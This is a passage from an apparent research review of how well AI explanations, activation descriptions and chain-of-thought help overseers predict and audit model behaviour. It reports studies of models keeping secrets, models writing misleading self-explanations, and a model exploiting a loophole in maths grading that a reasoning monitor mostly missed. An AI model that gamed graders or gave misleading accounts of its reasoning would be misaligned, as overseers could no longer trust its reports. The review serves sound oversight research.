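Karvonen and colleagues give the best reply to Li and colleagues. They built a similar set of invented people with shuffled facts and used it to test activation oracles, which are verbalizers with broader training. The oracles answered correctly about 14% of the time for open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5, compared with about 5% for an untrained verbalizer on the open models. The input contained only a name and the oracles had never learned the facts, so they must have used information in the activations that was not in the input text.

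This is good evidence against the view that verbalizers only repeat the input. It is weaker evidence of privileged information as Li and colleagues define it, because the models would state the same facts more than 80% of the time if asked. A fairer test for an overseer uses models trained to keep a secret. Karvonen and colleagues found that an oracle named a model's secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On one of their three secret-keeping tests, however, a black-box method that needs no activations did better than the oracle.

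In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) make a different case for activations. They asked a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to judge a blogger's age group, the period of a book or the native language of someone writing in English, and worded each request in 32 ways. For almost every wording, Qwen was more accurate reading descriptions of a few of its own activations than reading the text. But Claude Opus 4.8, a far more capable model, was much more accurate than Qwen from the text alone.

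Usable information accounts for both results. The activations come from the text, so the clues to a writer's native language must be in the text too, but Qwen could use them only in the descriptions. An overseer with a stronger model would gain much less, or nothing, from the descriptions.

Denamganaï proves a general version of this limit. If a transcript settles some fact, an ideal reader who has the transcript learns nothing more about that fact from a description of the activations. But an overseer can learn facts about the model itself from its activations, for example that its last round of training gave it a hidden habit, unless the overseer already knows all the model's weights and could compute the activations from the text. Privileged information is therefore possible in principle, and the place to look for it is in what the model's training added.

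Training natural language autoencoders doesn't specifically reward this sort of information. Bazzani and Mossing point out that a verbalizer could satisfy the reconstruction objective by repeating the input text word for word. Its description would be accurate and specific, but useless to anyone who has the transcript. In their experiments, the descriptions became less useful for identifying a book's period as training went on, even though the reconstructions were still improving.

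*Would this change your answer?* (2026) used a text-only control to test whether tools for reading activations help predict if a given change to a prompt would change what a model does. Three language models made predictions in 1,294 cases, first from the transcript alone and then with the tools, which included natural language autoencoders. From the transcript alone, they achieved an AUC of 0.79 to 0.82. None of the tools improved on this, and two made one model's predictions worse. According to Anthropic, the predictors did not simply ignore the tools. In one case, a description correctly indicated that the model was about to generate a random whole number within a range, which helped to predict the cause of an error. Such cases were evidently too rare, or too easy to work out from the transcript, to raise the overall score.

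## Testing whether an explanation helps predict the model

In a simulatability test, an observer sees how a model handled one input and predicts what it will do with a related one. The three language models took this kind of test when they predicted the effect of prompt changes, first from a transcript and then with tools for reading activations. The simulatability gain is the observer's accuracy with an explanation minus their accuracy without it. REV also subtracts a baseline, but it measures whether a rationale supports an answer, not whether it helps an observer predict what the model does.

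Suppose the auditor has the refused application that scored 580 and predicts the lender's decision on four altered versions of it. From the file alone, she thinks late payments were the main problem. The table shows how two true explanations might change her predictions.

| Change to the application | Model's decision | Prediction from the file | After "Income lowered the score" | After the postcode sentence |
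|---|---|---|---|---|
| A postcode with no penalty | grant (620) | refuse | refuse | grant |
| No late payments | refuse (595) | grant | grant | grant |
| Typical income | refuse (590) | refuse | grant | refuse |
| Typical income and no late payments | grant (605) | grant | grant | grant |

She gets two predictions right from the file alone, one after reading about income, and three after reading about postcode. The gain is therefore −25 percentage points for income and +25 for postcode. The remark about late payments would not change her predictions, so its gain would be zero.

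The idea of testing whether an explanation helps people predict a model goes back at least to a 2017 paper by Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim. Researchers now distinguish forward simulation, in which the observer predicts the output for the input being explained, from counterfactual simulation, in which the observer sees that output and predicts the output for an altered input. In 2020, Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal tested people both ways, using five explanation methods on text and tabular data. They found clear evidence of a benefit in very few cases, and people's ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones would help.

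*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) applied counterfactual simulation to explanations that language models write in ordinary prose. It proposes measuring their generality, which is whether an explanation also shows how the model handles other inputs, and their precision, which is whether the predictions people draw from it are correct. An input is "unsimulatable" if a reader cannot infer the model's answer to it from the explanation. The explanation "personal and financial factors" would leave nearly every altered application unsimulatable.

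### Normalized simulatability gain

Precision has no baseline, so an explanation can score well when the observer would have been right without it. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, subtract the accuracy without the explanation and divide by the room for improvement:

NSG = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, the normalized simulatability gain (NSG) is 0.09/0.30 = 0.30, or 30% of the possible improvement. A rise from 90% to 93% also gives 0.30 but corrects only a third as many predictions, so it helps to know the accuracies too.

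Mayne and colleagues tested 18 language models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Each model chose between two possible answers to each question and explained its choice. The questions came from seven datasets and asked, for example, whether a patient had heart disease, whether an employee would soon leave, or which group of people a self-driving car should hit.

For six datasets, the related input was another record from the same data that differed in at most two features, such as age group and cholesterol. Using existing records avoids impossible cases. An earlier method, which changed one feature at a time, had turned a patient in her sixties into one in her thirties who had gone through menopause after 40. A program generated the pairs for the car dilemmas. The test used 1,000 pairs per dataset, 7,000 in all, and five language models acted as observers.

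Without explanations, the observers predicted correctly 64% to 75% of the time, depending on the model. Explanations raised this by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The normalized gain was lowest for the smallest Qwen model, at 11.0%. It was highest for Gemma 3 4B, a small model, at 36.5%, compared with 28.4% for Claude Opus 4.5.

No explanation can make a model fully predictable if the model's answers to the same question vary. Mayne and colleagues estimated this limit for two models by asking them the same questions repeatedly. An observer who always knew Qwen 3 32B's most likely answer would have had a normalized gain of 77.8%. The model's explanations gave a gain of only 35.6%, so they left out a lot that was predictable.

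Some of the improvement came from correcting the observers' tendency to overestimate the effect of small changes. When a model's answer stayed the same, observers wrongly predicted a change 17% to 39% of the time without the explanation and 12% to 20% of the time with it. A general remark that the model's answers seldom change might have had some of the same effect.

### Explanations borrowed from another model

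Almost any sensible explanation might help an observer think about a case. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer. They used the top three models in each family.

| Family being predicted | NSG with the model's own explanation | NSG with another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
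| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every model family, a model's own explanation helped predict its behavior more than another model's explanation did, even when the other model was stronger. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. Part of the advantage may come from the reasoning some models write before they answer, but the Gemma models write none and still had a small advantage.

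In the same figures, a borrowed explanation achieved 88% to 95% of the gain. Its author had no access to the model it was supposedly explaining and knew only the question and the answer, which the observers also knew. Most of the gain is therefore usable information in the earlier sense, because it helped the observers draw conclusions from what they already had. An overseer could get that help from any capable model, and only the remaining 5% to 12% of the gain had to come from the model being explained.

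*Would this change your answer?* found no such advantage in a different test. After two models were trained on the same data about how prompt changes affected one of them, the other predicted those effects just as well. The training data may have revealed so much about the model's behaviour that self-knowledge could add little, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict.

### Explanations that misled every observer

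In one car dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between continuing straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It continued straight and explained that, with equal numbers on each side, it preferred not to take active measures. Anyone who believed this explanation would have predicted that it would also continue straight when the positions of the men and women were swapped. Instead, it swerved and hit the men.

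Mayne and colleagues call an explanation "highly misleading" if all five observers predict wrongly after reading it. Among the ten models whose rates they list, the share of highly misleading explanations ranged from 5.8% (Gemini 3 Flash) to 15.1% (the smallest Qwen model). The definition doesn't require that the observers would have been right without the explanation, so the share that changed all five predictions from right to wrong may be lower.

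Misleading explanations can also be concentrated in one kind of question. Gemma 3 12B had a normalized gain of 33.7% over all seven datasets, but −30.4% on the car dilemmas. An overseer who knew only the overall figure would trust its explanations on the car dilemmas, where they made predictions worse.

### People compared with language-model judges

All the observers so far were language models. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran a similar test with both people and language models, using yes-or-no questions from StrategyQA. One question was whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley. The model answered no and explained that Oscars have a different shape, weight and purpose. The observer then had to predict the model's answer to a follow-up question about whether Oscars modified to the standard size, shape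 and weight could replace the pins.

Three language models each wrote a set of follow-up questions, and four more sets came from controlled edits based on Grice's maxims. These edits changed an assumption (as with the Oscars), replaced a word with a related one, swapped a word like "all" for "some", or added background facts.

Twenty-eight student volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers, first without its explanations and then with them. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or roughly 15 more correct predictions out of 700, while their average confidence on a five-point scale rose from 3.21 to 4.38. Accuracy improved most on follow-up questions that added background facts, from 76% to 82%. On questions that changed an assumption, accuracy was 36% without explanations and 40% with them, both below the 50% expected from a coin toss.

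Explanations therefore made people much surer of their predictions but hardly more accurate. The small improvement in accuracy may be due to chance. Everyone saw the explanations in the second round, so practice may also have contributed to the increases in both confidence and accuracy. Hong and Roth acknowledge that the study was too small to measure small effects well.

The volunteers' comments show how an explanation can help or hurt their predictions. One explanation mentioned a programme that provides free or cheaper lunches to eligible pupils, and a volunteer used this to predict the answer to a question about school lunches. Another explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. A volunteer inferred from it that the model would call police work dangerous, and changed a correct prediction to a wrong one.

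The language-model judges seemed to gain far more. Accuracy rose by an average of about 30 percentage points for the weaker judge, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and about 15 for the stronger one, GPT-4.1. But the judges could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong answer, while people had to choose yes or no. An explanation could therefore raise a judge's score just by leading it to guess more often.

The detailed results for one condition show how much this matters. In this condition, GPT-4 wrote both the follow-up questions and the step-by-step explanations.

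| Weaker judge | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of questions on which it guessed | 56.6% | 91.4% |
| Accuracy when it guessed | 84.3% | 88.2% |
| Accuracy, counting refusals as wrong | 47.6% | 80.7% |
| Accuracy if a coin toss replaced each refusal | 69.3% | 85.0% |

With coin tosses, the gain falls from 33 points to 16. The same correction reduces the stronger judge's gain in this condition from 15 points to 7. Both corrected gains are well above the one point that people gained on follow-up questions written by GPT-4, though people answered fewer questions and saw a mixture of two kinds of explanation.

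The judges were also poor substitutes for these participants. On the questions that both answered, the weaker judge made the same prediction as the participants about 60% of the time and the stronger judge about 57%, when random guessing would produce 50% agreement. An automated test may fairly indicate how much an explanation would help an automated monitor, but this study gives little reason to expect the explanation to help a human auditor as much.

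### What a gain near zero can mean

Suppose an observer predicts a model's behavior correctly in 70 of 100 cases, both with and without explanations. The explanations may have changed no predictions, or they may have corrected 15 and spoiled 15 others. An overseer could ignore explanations that changed nothing, but would want to know which to believe if some helped and others misled.

*Would this change your answer?* found this kind of cancelling with descriptions from natural language autoencoders. The descriptions lowered the observer's accuracy from 73% to 63% when a prompt change altered the model's behaviour, and raised it from 74% to 81% when the change had no effect. This happened because the descriptions mostly pushed the observer towards predicting no effect.

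A study can show this by counting corrected and spoiled predictions separately. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) does so for the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its answer. It labels the reasoning "actively helpful" if the observer is right with it and wrong without it, and "actively harmful" in the reverse case.

Even these counts don't show whether an explanation is true. "Income lowered the score" is true, but it made one of the auditor's predictions wrong because she overestimated how much income mattered. A false explanation can also improve predictions, as the false notices about thin credit files would, even for an observer who believes it. If the lender said that its model penalises people who live far from a branch, and most of the penalised postcodes happened to be far from one, an observer who believed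 the lender would still predict many decisions correctly.

Mayne and colleagues present normalized gain as a measure of faithfulness, on the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behavior in related cases. This suits explanations that state a general rule, like GPT-5.2's remark about active measures, but a true statement that only repeats the output would score zero, the same as an even mixture of helpful and misleading explanations. A study should therefore report accuracy and informativeness separately, measuring accuracy by how often an explanation's claims are correct when tested directly and informativeness by how much the explanation improves predictions.

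### The choice of related inputs

In the lending table, the postcode sentence had a gain of 25 points because one of the four altered applications had a different postcode. Without that row, its gain would be zero. If every row changed only the postcode, the same sentence about the same model could raise her accuracy from 0% to 100%.

Published gains vary in the same way. Mayne and colleagues measured a normalized gain, averaged over all 18 models, of 42.8% on a diabetes dataset and 6.0% on the car dilemmas. The gain also fell as they allowed the related input to differ in more features. This is reasonable for a local explanation, but it means that the choice of how many features may differ strongly affects the score.

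If the inputs are too far apart, the test can measure the observer's other knowledge of the model rather than the explanation. Mayne and colleagues take an example from *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, in which a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because a hummingbird weighs two grams and a pea weighs one. The related question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. To predict the answer, the observer needs the model's estimate of a dollar bill's weight, which the explanation doesn't mention.

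The choice of test can change which kind of explanation looks best. Hong and Roth studied yes-or-no questions and found no clear difference between step-by-step reasoning and a justification written after the answer. Mayne and colleagues found that the explanations Qwen models gave to users were more helpful than the models' step-by-step reasoning, which was over five times as long.

A reading test gave the opposite result. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026), three language models answered a question about a passage, and a judge predicted their answers to another question about the same passage. Step-by-step reasoning raised the share of exactly correct predictions by 18 to 24 points, while justifications written after the answer raised it by only 3 to 4.5. Naming the passage's most influential sentence raised it by 10 to 17 points, but naming only the most influential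 word made almost no difference.

In one example from the reading test, the follow-up question asked when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. In its reasoning about the earlier question, the model had already written that the passage mentioned only an Office of Western Medicine, so the judge correctly predicted that the model would decline to answer. Step-by-step reasoning probably does well when the two questions overlap like this. Much of the benefit also wasn't specific to the model that produced the reasoning. Llama 3's reasoning added 24 points when the judge predicted Llama 3 and an average of 18 when it predicted the other two models.

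*Would this change your answer?* challenges the positive results most directly. It tested explanations of unexpected behaviour in open-ended conversations, and explanations by two Qwen models did not improve the predictions of any of the five observers. After the models were trained on the results of earlier investigations, their explanations helped weak observers but made strong ones less accurate, because they gave specific causes confidently and these were often wrong. Explaining a yes-or-no classification of a patient described by a dozen features is evidently much easier than explaining an odd mistake in a long conversation.

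### Rare behaviour

Auditors usually look for uncommon behaviour, and average accuracy can hide a failure to predict it. Suppose a test has 1,000 pairs of applications that differ only in postcode, and the lender's decision changes in 20 of them. An observer who always predicts "no change" is right 98% of the time but misses all 20 cases where the postcode changed the decision.

Now suppose that with explanations, the observer catches 16 of the 20 changes but also predicts a change in 49 of the other 980 pairs. That makes 53 errors instead of 20, so accuracy falls to 94.7% and the normalized gain is (0.947 − 0.98)/0.02 = −1.65. These explanations would be very useful to an auditor, who could find 16 of the 20 changes by checking only 65 pairs, yet the normalized gain rates them as badly misleading.

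Hase and Potts avoid this problem by using a different score when the behaviour may be rare:

G-mean = √(share of real cases caught × (1 − false-alarm rate))

The observer who always predicts "no change" scores 0 because they catch none of the changes. The observer with explanations scores √(0.8 × 0.95) = 0.87. Unlike accuracy, this score doesn't improve just because the behaviour is rare.

Hase and Potts also trained models to write reasoning that helps an observer predict them. In one test, they planted cues in the prompt, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. The observer then had to judge whether the cue had influenced the model. Training improved the G-mean on this test by up to 35 points, and improved accuracy on ordinary related questions by about 2 points. The two scores aren't directly comparable, but testing only on ordinary questions would have missed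 most of the benefit.

An explanation can also be right about ordinary cases but omit the factor an auditor is looking for. In the income dataset, where models predicted whether a person earned over $50,000, Mayne and colleagues found no general tendency for explanations to mislead more when race, sex or age changed. But in one case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its prediction when the person's race and marital status changed, although its explanation had mentioned neither. An auditor checking for discrimination is looking for cases like this, even though one case hardly affects an average over thousands of pairs.

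As *Would this change your answer?* points out, someone who suspects a factor can vary it and watch the output, so predicting the result is not useful in itself. In one of its examples, a model asked to pick two shows from a list of 14 always included *Phineas and Ferb*, and its reasoning mentioned that the show had been a big hit. When the researchers moved the show from the top of the list to the bottom, the model picked it only 4 times out of 30. Anyone could run that experiment, but nothing in the reasoning suggested testing list position. Similarly, the auditor can easily resubmit an application to a lender's model once she suspects the postcode, but a gain measured on pairs that someone else chose doesn't show whether the explanation would have made her suspect it.

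## Information about the question the overseer is asking

An explanation can give an auditor a lot of information about a model's output but none about what she is checking. Suppose that for each loan it grants, a lender's software records the amount, either $5,000 or $10,000, and whether it used the applicant's postcode. The two possible values of each part are equally likely, and the parts are independent, so the record holds two bits. The auditor gets a true explanation before she sees the record.

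| What the explanation reveals | Bits about the record | Bits about postcode | Bits about postcode if she already knows the amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| The amount | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Whether the software used the postcode | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Whether the software used the postcode only for the larger loan, or only for the smaller | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The amount contains half the information in the record, but she still gives postcode a 50% chance after learning it. The explanation in the last row is just as useless to her on its own, but it answers her question once she knows the amount.

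### Splitting the information in written reasoning

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, prove a general version of this for the reasoning that a language model writes before its answer. Call the prompt X, the written reasoning Z, the output O and the property of interest Y. The property might be whether a piece of code works only on the tests the model has seen. They assume that Y depends only on the prompt and the output, so the reasoning adds nothing about Y for an ideal reader who has both. Then the mutual information between reasoning and output splits in two:

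I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | Y, X)

The first term on the right is the information the reasoning gives about the property, and the second is the information it gives about the rest of the output. To prove the equation, we count the information that Z carries about O and Y together in two orders. Taking the property first and then the output gives the right-hand side. Taking the output first gives the left-hand side plus whatever Z adds about the property once the output is known, which is zero by assumption. For the explanation that reveals only the loan amount, the equation is 1 = 0 + 1.

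Neither term can be negative, so reasoning that is informative about the property must also be informative about the output. The reverse doesn't hold, because all the information could be in the second term. When a model can solve a task only by writing out its reasoning, that reasoning must be informative about the output, but Anwar and colleagues point out that it may still not be informative about a particular property. Reasoning can also be informative about the output for trivial reasons, such as quoting part of it.

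### How much a reader's accuracy can rise

Let δ be the accuracy of an ideal reader who has the prompt and the reasoning, minus the accuracy of an ideal reader who has only the prompt. Anwar and colleagues show that

0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 · I(Y; Z | X))

with the information in natural units (one bit is 0.693 of these). An ideal reader always picks the likeliest answer, so reading the reasoning can't improve their accuracy by more than it shifts the probabilities. A standard result, Pinsker's inequality, limits the size of that shift to the square root of twice the information.

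In the earlier example of 100 lenders, a truthful attribution gave the auditor 0.61 bits of information about whether a lender relies on postcode. Her best guess was right 50% of the time before she read it and 90% of the time afterwards, a gain of 40 percentage points. The bound allows a gain of up to 92 points. It can be halved to 46, much closer to the actual gain, because the proof counts both the probability that one answer gains and the equal probability that the others lose.

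Because of the square root, just a hundredth of a bit can be enough to raise accuracy on an evenly balanced yes-or-no question from 50% to almost 56%. But Anwar and colleagues calculate that for such a question the reasoning must supply at least 0.12 bits for 70% accuracy, 0.53 bits for 90% and 0.92 bits for 99%. Going from 90% to 99% therefore adds nearly as much to the minimum as going from 70% to 90%.

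Information about the property doesn't guarantee a gain in accuracy either. The labels "finances" and "residential history" gave the auditor 0.19 bits about whether postcode had decided a refusal, but her best guess was "not postcode" whichever label she saw, so she was right 90% of the time with or without them. She could still use the labels to choose which refusals to investigate, and the value of that depends on payoffs, which accuracy doesn't measure.

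Some properties of an output are easier than others to judge from the model's reasoning. Anwar and colleagues prove that reading the output can work much better than reading the reasoning only if the reasoning leaves the output uncertain and the property depends on how that uncertainty is resolved. A plan for a program usually reveals whether the output will contain code, but even a plan with a correct algorithm may not reveal whether the program will crash, if that depends on a detail the model settles only when it writes the code. The plan "Score the applicant on all available data" likewise leaves open what the auditor wants to know.

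### Misreading the reasoning and misjudging the property

Real readers fall short of the ideal in two ways. They may misread the reasoning and expect the wrong output, which Anwar and colleagues call the information gap. Or they may expect the right output but misjudge whether it has the property, which they call elicitation error.

The auditor could make either mistake with the lender whose formula contained R17, the index that the software looks up by postcode. If the reasoning mentions "the usual adjustment" and she doesn't realise that this means R17, she has misread it. If she correctly expects R17 to appear in the calculation but thinks it has nothing to do with postcodes, she has misjudged the property.

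The theory measures each error as a KL divergence, which is zero when the reader's probabilities match the true ones and grows as they diverge. If G is the average information gap and E the average elicitation error, then

shortfall in accuracy ≤ √(2 · (G + E))

This is only an upper limit, and the first error can be large without doing any harm. For example, a reader who constantly gets the loan amount wrong has a large information gap, but may still be right about the postcode every time.

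An overseer can eliminate misreading by letting the model that wrote the reasoning continue from it, then judging what the model produces. That doesn't help with misjudging, which requires a more capable reader or clearer criteria. Anwar and colleagues expect misjudging to be the bigger problem with current language models, which are not very good at hiding information in their reasoning.

In one experiment, a language model read 1,000 solutions to maths problems and judged whether each was an honest attempt or exploited a loophole in the marking. It wrongly accused 53% of the honest attempts of cheating. After the researchers rewrote its instructions to explain, among other things, that ordinary algebra is not cheating, it wrongly accused 13%. The solutions were the same, so the improvement came entirely from the model's criteria for judging them. The error rate would probably be higher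 on new solutions, because the researchers tuned the instructions on these ones.

Misreading is also common, at least among people. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) deleted sentences one at a time from two models' reasoning about school maths problems and recorded which deletions changed the meaning of a later sentence. They then showed 80 people four earlier sentences and asked which one the later sentence depended on. People were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. On the half of the questions where most people agreed, the popular answer was right 40% of the time.

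In one illustration, the model's statement that each sprint is 60 metres depended on the sentence "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", not on the sentence that had introduced the figure. This is less alarming than it first appears, because deleting a filler sentence may change what the model says next without changing how it solves the problem, and few overseers need to predict that. But the result is a good reason not to trust a reader's sense of which sentence led to which.

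In this theory, the output contains all the available information about the property, so an ideal reader never does better with the reasoning than with the output. A limited reader may do better with the reasoning, because it can contain more usable information. For example, a sentence about "poor repayment in this area" is easier to notice than R17 in a calculation.

### Legibility and coverage

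In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) propose two scores for written reasoning, each from 0 to 4. Legibility measures whether the person who set the task can follow the text unaided. Coverage measures whether the text contains all the reasoning that person would need to reach the model's output. A language model assigns the scores, using instructions that include examples for a right-angled triangle with short sides of 3 and 4, where the model being assessed answers that the longest side is 5.

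| Written reasoning | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Pythagoras' theorem and every step of the arithmetic | 4 | 4 |
| The same argument in German, for a question in English | 0 | 4 |
| The arithmetic without the theorem | 4 | 3 |
| Only that the square root of 25 is 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 0 |

Five models from 2025 averaged between 97% and nearly 100% of the maximum score for legibility, and between 95% and 99% for coverage, on hard problems they had solved correctly. Emmons and colleagues present the scores as a low-effort way to notice if future models become harder to follow. They state that reasoning can be legible even if it is uninformative about the output, and that neither score measures faithfulness.

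Reasoning can get full marks on both scores without answering the auditor's question. Suppose an applicant's income alone is low enough for a refusal, but the model also deducts points for her postcode. Reasoning that mentions her income but not her postcode would be easy to follow and would lead any reader to the refusal, so it could score 4 on both.

Anwar and colleagues used the same scores on versions of a model that worked on maths problems with a loophole in the marking. Two versions had almost identical scores, about 3.3 for coverage and 3.95 for legibility, but one exploited the loophole in 97% of its answers and the other in 1%. A monitor that read their reasoning judged only 6% of cases correctly for the first version and 94% for the second. This was a harsh test of the scores, because they are meant for correct solutions and the first version solved only about 1% of the problems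 correctly.

Accuracy is misleading here, as it was for rare behaviour. A monitor that called every answer honest would have been right about 99% of the time for the second version and 3% of the time for the first, so the actual monitor's 94% accuracy is poor evidence that the reasoning was informative about cheating.

*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* scores legibility by how often a weak model gets the right answer from part of a stronger model's reasoning, instead of relying on a judge's opinion. GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate of the 12 models tested, ranked eleventh on this measure, although Emmons and colleagues had given it near-maximum scores for both legibility and coverage.

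The same study tested whether reasoning that helps a weak model finish a problem also helps it spot mistakes. On maths problems, the higher a model's reasoning scored, the more often a weak checker was right when it flagged a solution as wrong (a rank correlation of 0.90 when the researchers had inserted the errors). On graduate-level science questions, this relationship disappeared after the researchers allowed for the length of the reasoning. They suggest that the checkers didn't know enough science. A reader can verify arithmetic from the page, but clear writing won't help someone who knows no chemistry spot a false claim about it.

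### Questions about how the model reached its output

The split between the two kinds of information assumes that the output determines the property, but a real loan decision doesn't show whether the model used the applicant's postcode. Suppose a lender refuses every application in a batch, and its model's reasoning truthfully cites postcode in half of them. The reasoning carries no information about the output, because every output is a refusal, but it carries one bit about whether the model used postcode. An explanation can therefore help answer a question about how a model reached its output without carrying any information about the output. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that their model may not apply to such questions. The bound on accuracy still applies, because its proof uses only the information about the property.

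In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) study one such question: which steps in a model's reasoning made a difference to its answer? They stopped the reasoning after each step and let the model finish 50 times to estimate the probability that it would reach its original final answer. They counted a step as consequential if it changed that probability by more than 10 percentage points. In one geometry solution, the model twice wrote that it might have made an error. The first remark had no effect on the probability, while the second, about the coordinates of a point, raised it from 52% to 94%.

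In one small model's solutions, only about 2% of steps were consequential. Du and colleagues asked other language models to identify these steps from the text and scored the results by average precision. Random guessing scores about 0.02, and even a perfect judge would score only about 0.6 because the labels come from a limited number of samples. The best untrained judge scored about a ninth of that. Judges trained for the task reached 0.28 to 0.30 on solutions with wrong answers, but at most 0.10 on solutions with right ones. Solutions with wrong answers may have been easier to judge because the consequential step was often the line that stated the answer.

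These judges could read every step, so legibility was not the obstacle. But "consequential" is defined narrowly here. A step scores zero if the model would almost always have written something equivalent at that point, even if the answer depends on that step. For example, if a lender's model deducted points for postcode in every application, the sentence making that deduction could count as inconsequential.

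## What an explanation is worth for a decision

The auditor reads explanations to decide whether to approve a model or suspend it. If she would do the same thing whichever explanation she received, the explanation is worth nothing to her, even if it shifts her beliefs a little. The value of information measures this worth as the expected payoff of the best decision someone can make with a signal, minus the expected payoff of the best decision they can make without it.

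In terms of costs, let c(a, s) be the cost of taking action a when the truth is s. The value of an explanation E is then

V(E) = minₐ Σₛ p(s) c(a, s) − Σₑ p(e) minₐ Σₛ p(s | e) c(a, s)

The first term is the loss from the best action for someone who knows only the general odds. The second is her average loss when she can choose a different action after each possible explanation e.

The idea comes from decision analysis. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* cites Robert Schlaifer, who in 1959 measured the value as the average gain in money, and Ronald Howard, who in 1967 measured it as the most that someone should pay for the signal. The value is never negative for an ideal user, because she can always ignore the signal. Real people can do worse with a signal than without it, because they may misinterpret it or give it too much or too little weight (*A Bayesian Framework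 for Human-AI Collaboration*, 2026).

### Two explanations of the lender's model

Suppose an auditor must approve or suspend a lender's model, and 20% of such models rely on postcode. Approving a model that relies on postcode carries a loss of 3, suspending one that doesn't carries a loss of 1, and correct decisions carry no loss. Without an explanation, approving has an expected loss of 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 and suspending has an expected loss of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so the auditor approves.

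An imperfect attribution tool flags postcode for 80% of the models that rely on postcode and 10% of the models that don't. The table covers both possible results.

| Result | Share that rely on postcode | Share that are clean | Chance that this model relies on it | Best action | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool names postcode | 0.16 | 0.08 | 67% | suspend | 0.08 × 1 = 0.08 |
| Tool doesn't name it | 0.04 | 0.72 | 5% | approve | 0.04 × 3 = 0.12 |

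The total cost is 0.2, so the explanation is worth 0.4. A perfect explanation would be worth 0.6.

A second tool prints "location" for 50% of the models that rely on postcode and for 40% of the clean ones. The auditor puts the chance that a model relies on postcode at 24% if the tool prints "location" and at 17% if it doesn't. She should suspend a model only when that chance is above 25%, the point where approving and suspending have equal expected losses. She therefore approves every model, so the explanation has no value for her decision, although it carries about 0.005 bits of information about whether the model relies on postcode.

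That result is sensitive to the loss from approving a bad model. If that loss were 3.5, the point of indifference would fall to 22%, she would suspend after reading "location", and the explanation would be worth 0.03. The first tool's value also depends on how common bad models are. If only 5% of models relied on postcode, it would be worth 0.025 instead of 0.4, and below 4% it would be worth nothing, because even a model it flagged would be likely enough to be clean that she would approve it.

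Small amounts of information are often worth disproportionately little. QuantEcon's online lecture *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* describes a result by Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz that explains why a buyer's demand for information can jump from nothing to a substantial amount as the price falls. An overseer may likewise be right to ignore a slightly informative explanation but pay a lot for a much more informative one.

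### Comparing explanations for every decision at once

A regulator who buys one tool for many auditors can't repeat this calculation for each one. The lecture notes *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) distinguish valuing a signal for one fixed decision from finding a ranking of signals that holds for all decisions. Blackwell's *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) studied such a ranking, in which one signal is more informative than another if it lets a decision-maker achieve everything the other could in every decision problem.

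We can check this by asking whether someone could produce the second signal by adding noise to the first, which would make it a "garbling" of the first. Suppose the auditor has the tool that names postcode. She writes "location" with probability 0.53 when the tool names postcode and 0.39 when it doesn't. She therefore writes it for 0.8 × 0.53 + 0.2 × 0.39 = 50% of bad models and 0.1 × 0.53 + 0.9 × 0.39 = 40% of clean ones, the same rates as the second tool. The second tool can't be worth more than the first, whatever the payoffs, because anyone with the first could imitate the second.

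Blackwell's theorem adds the converse: if one signal is never worth less than another in any decision, the other must be a garbling of it. The 1951 paper proved this for cases with two possible truths, such as "relies on postcode" and "clean", and left the general case open. QuantEcon credits the full result to *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953), which compares signals about two possible truths by their rates of the two kinds of error. If the auditor accepts suspending 40% of clean models, the "location" tool lets her catch 50% of bad ones. With the postcode tool, she could catch 87% of bad models at the same 40% by suspending every model the tool names and a third of the rest.

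Many pairs of explanations can't be ranked this way. A cautious tool might name postcode for half of the bad models and for none of the clean ones. Neither this tool nor the first is a garbling of the other, so which is better depends on the loss from each kind of mistake. In the table, suspending a clean model always has a loss of 1.

| Cost of approving a bad model | Value of the first tool (80% and 10%) | Value of "location" (50% and 40%) | Value of the cautious tool (50% and 0%) |
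|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, the auditor suspends every model regardless of the tools' results, because even a small chance of approving a bad one is unacceptable.

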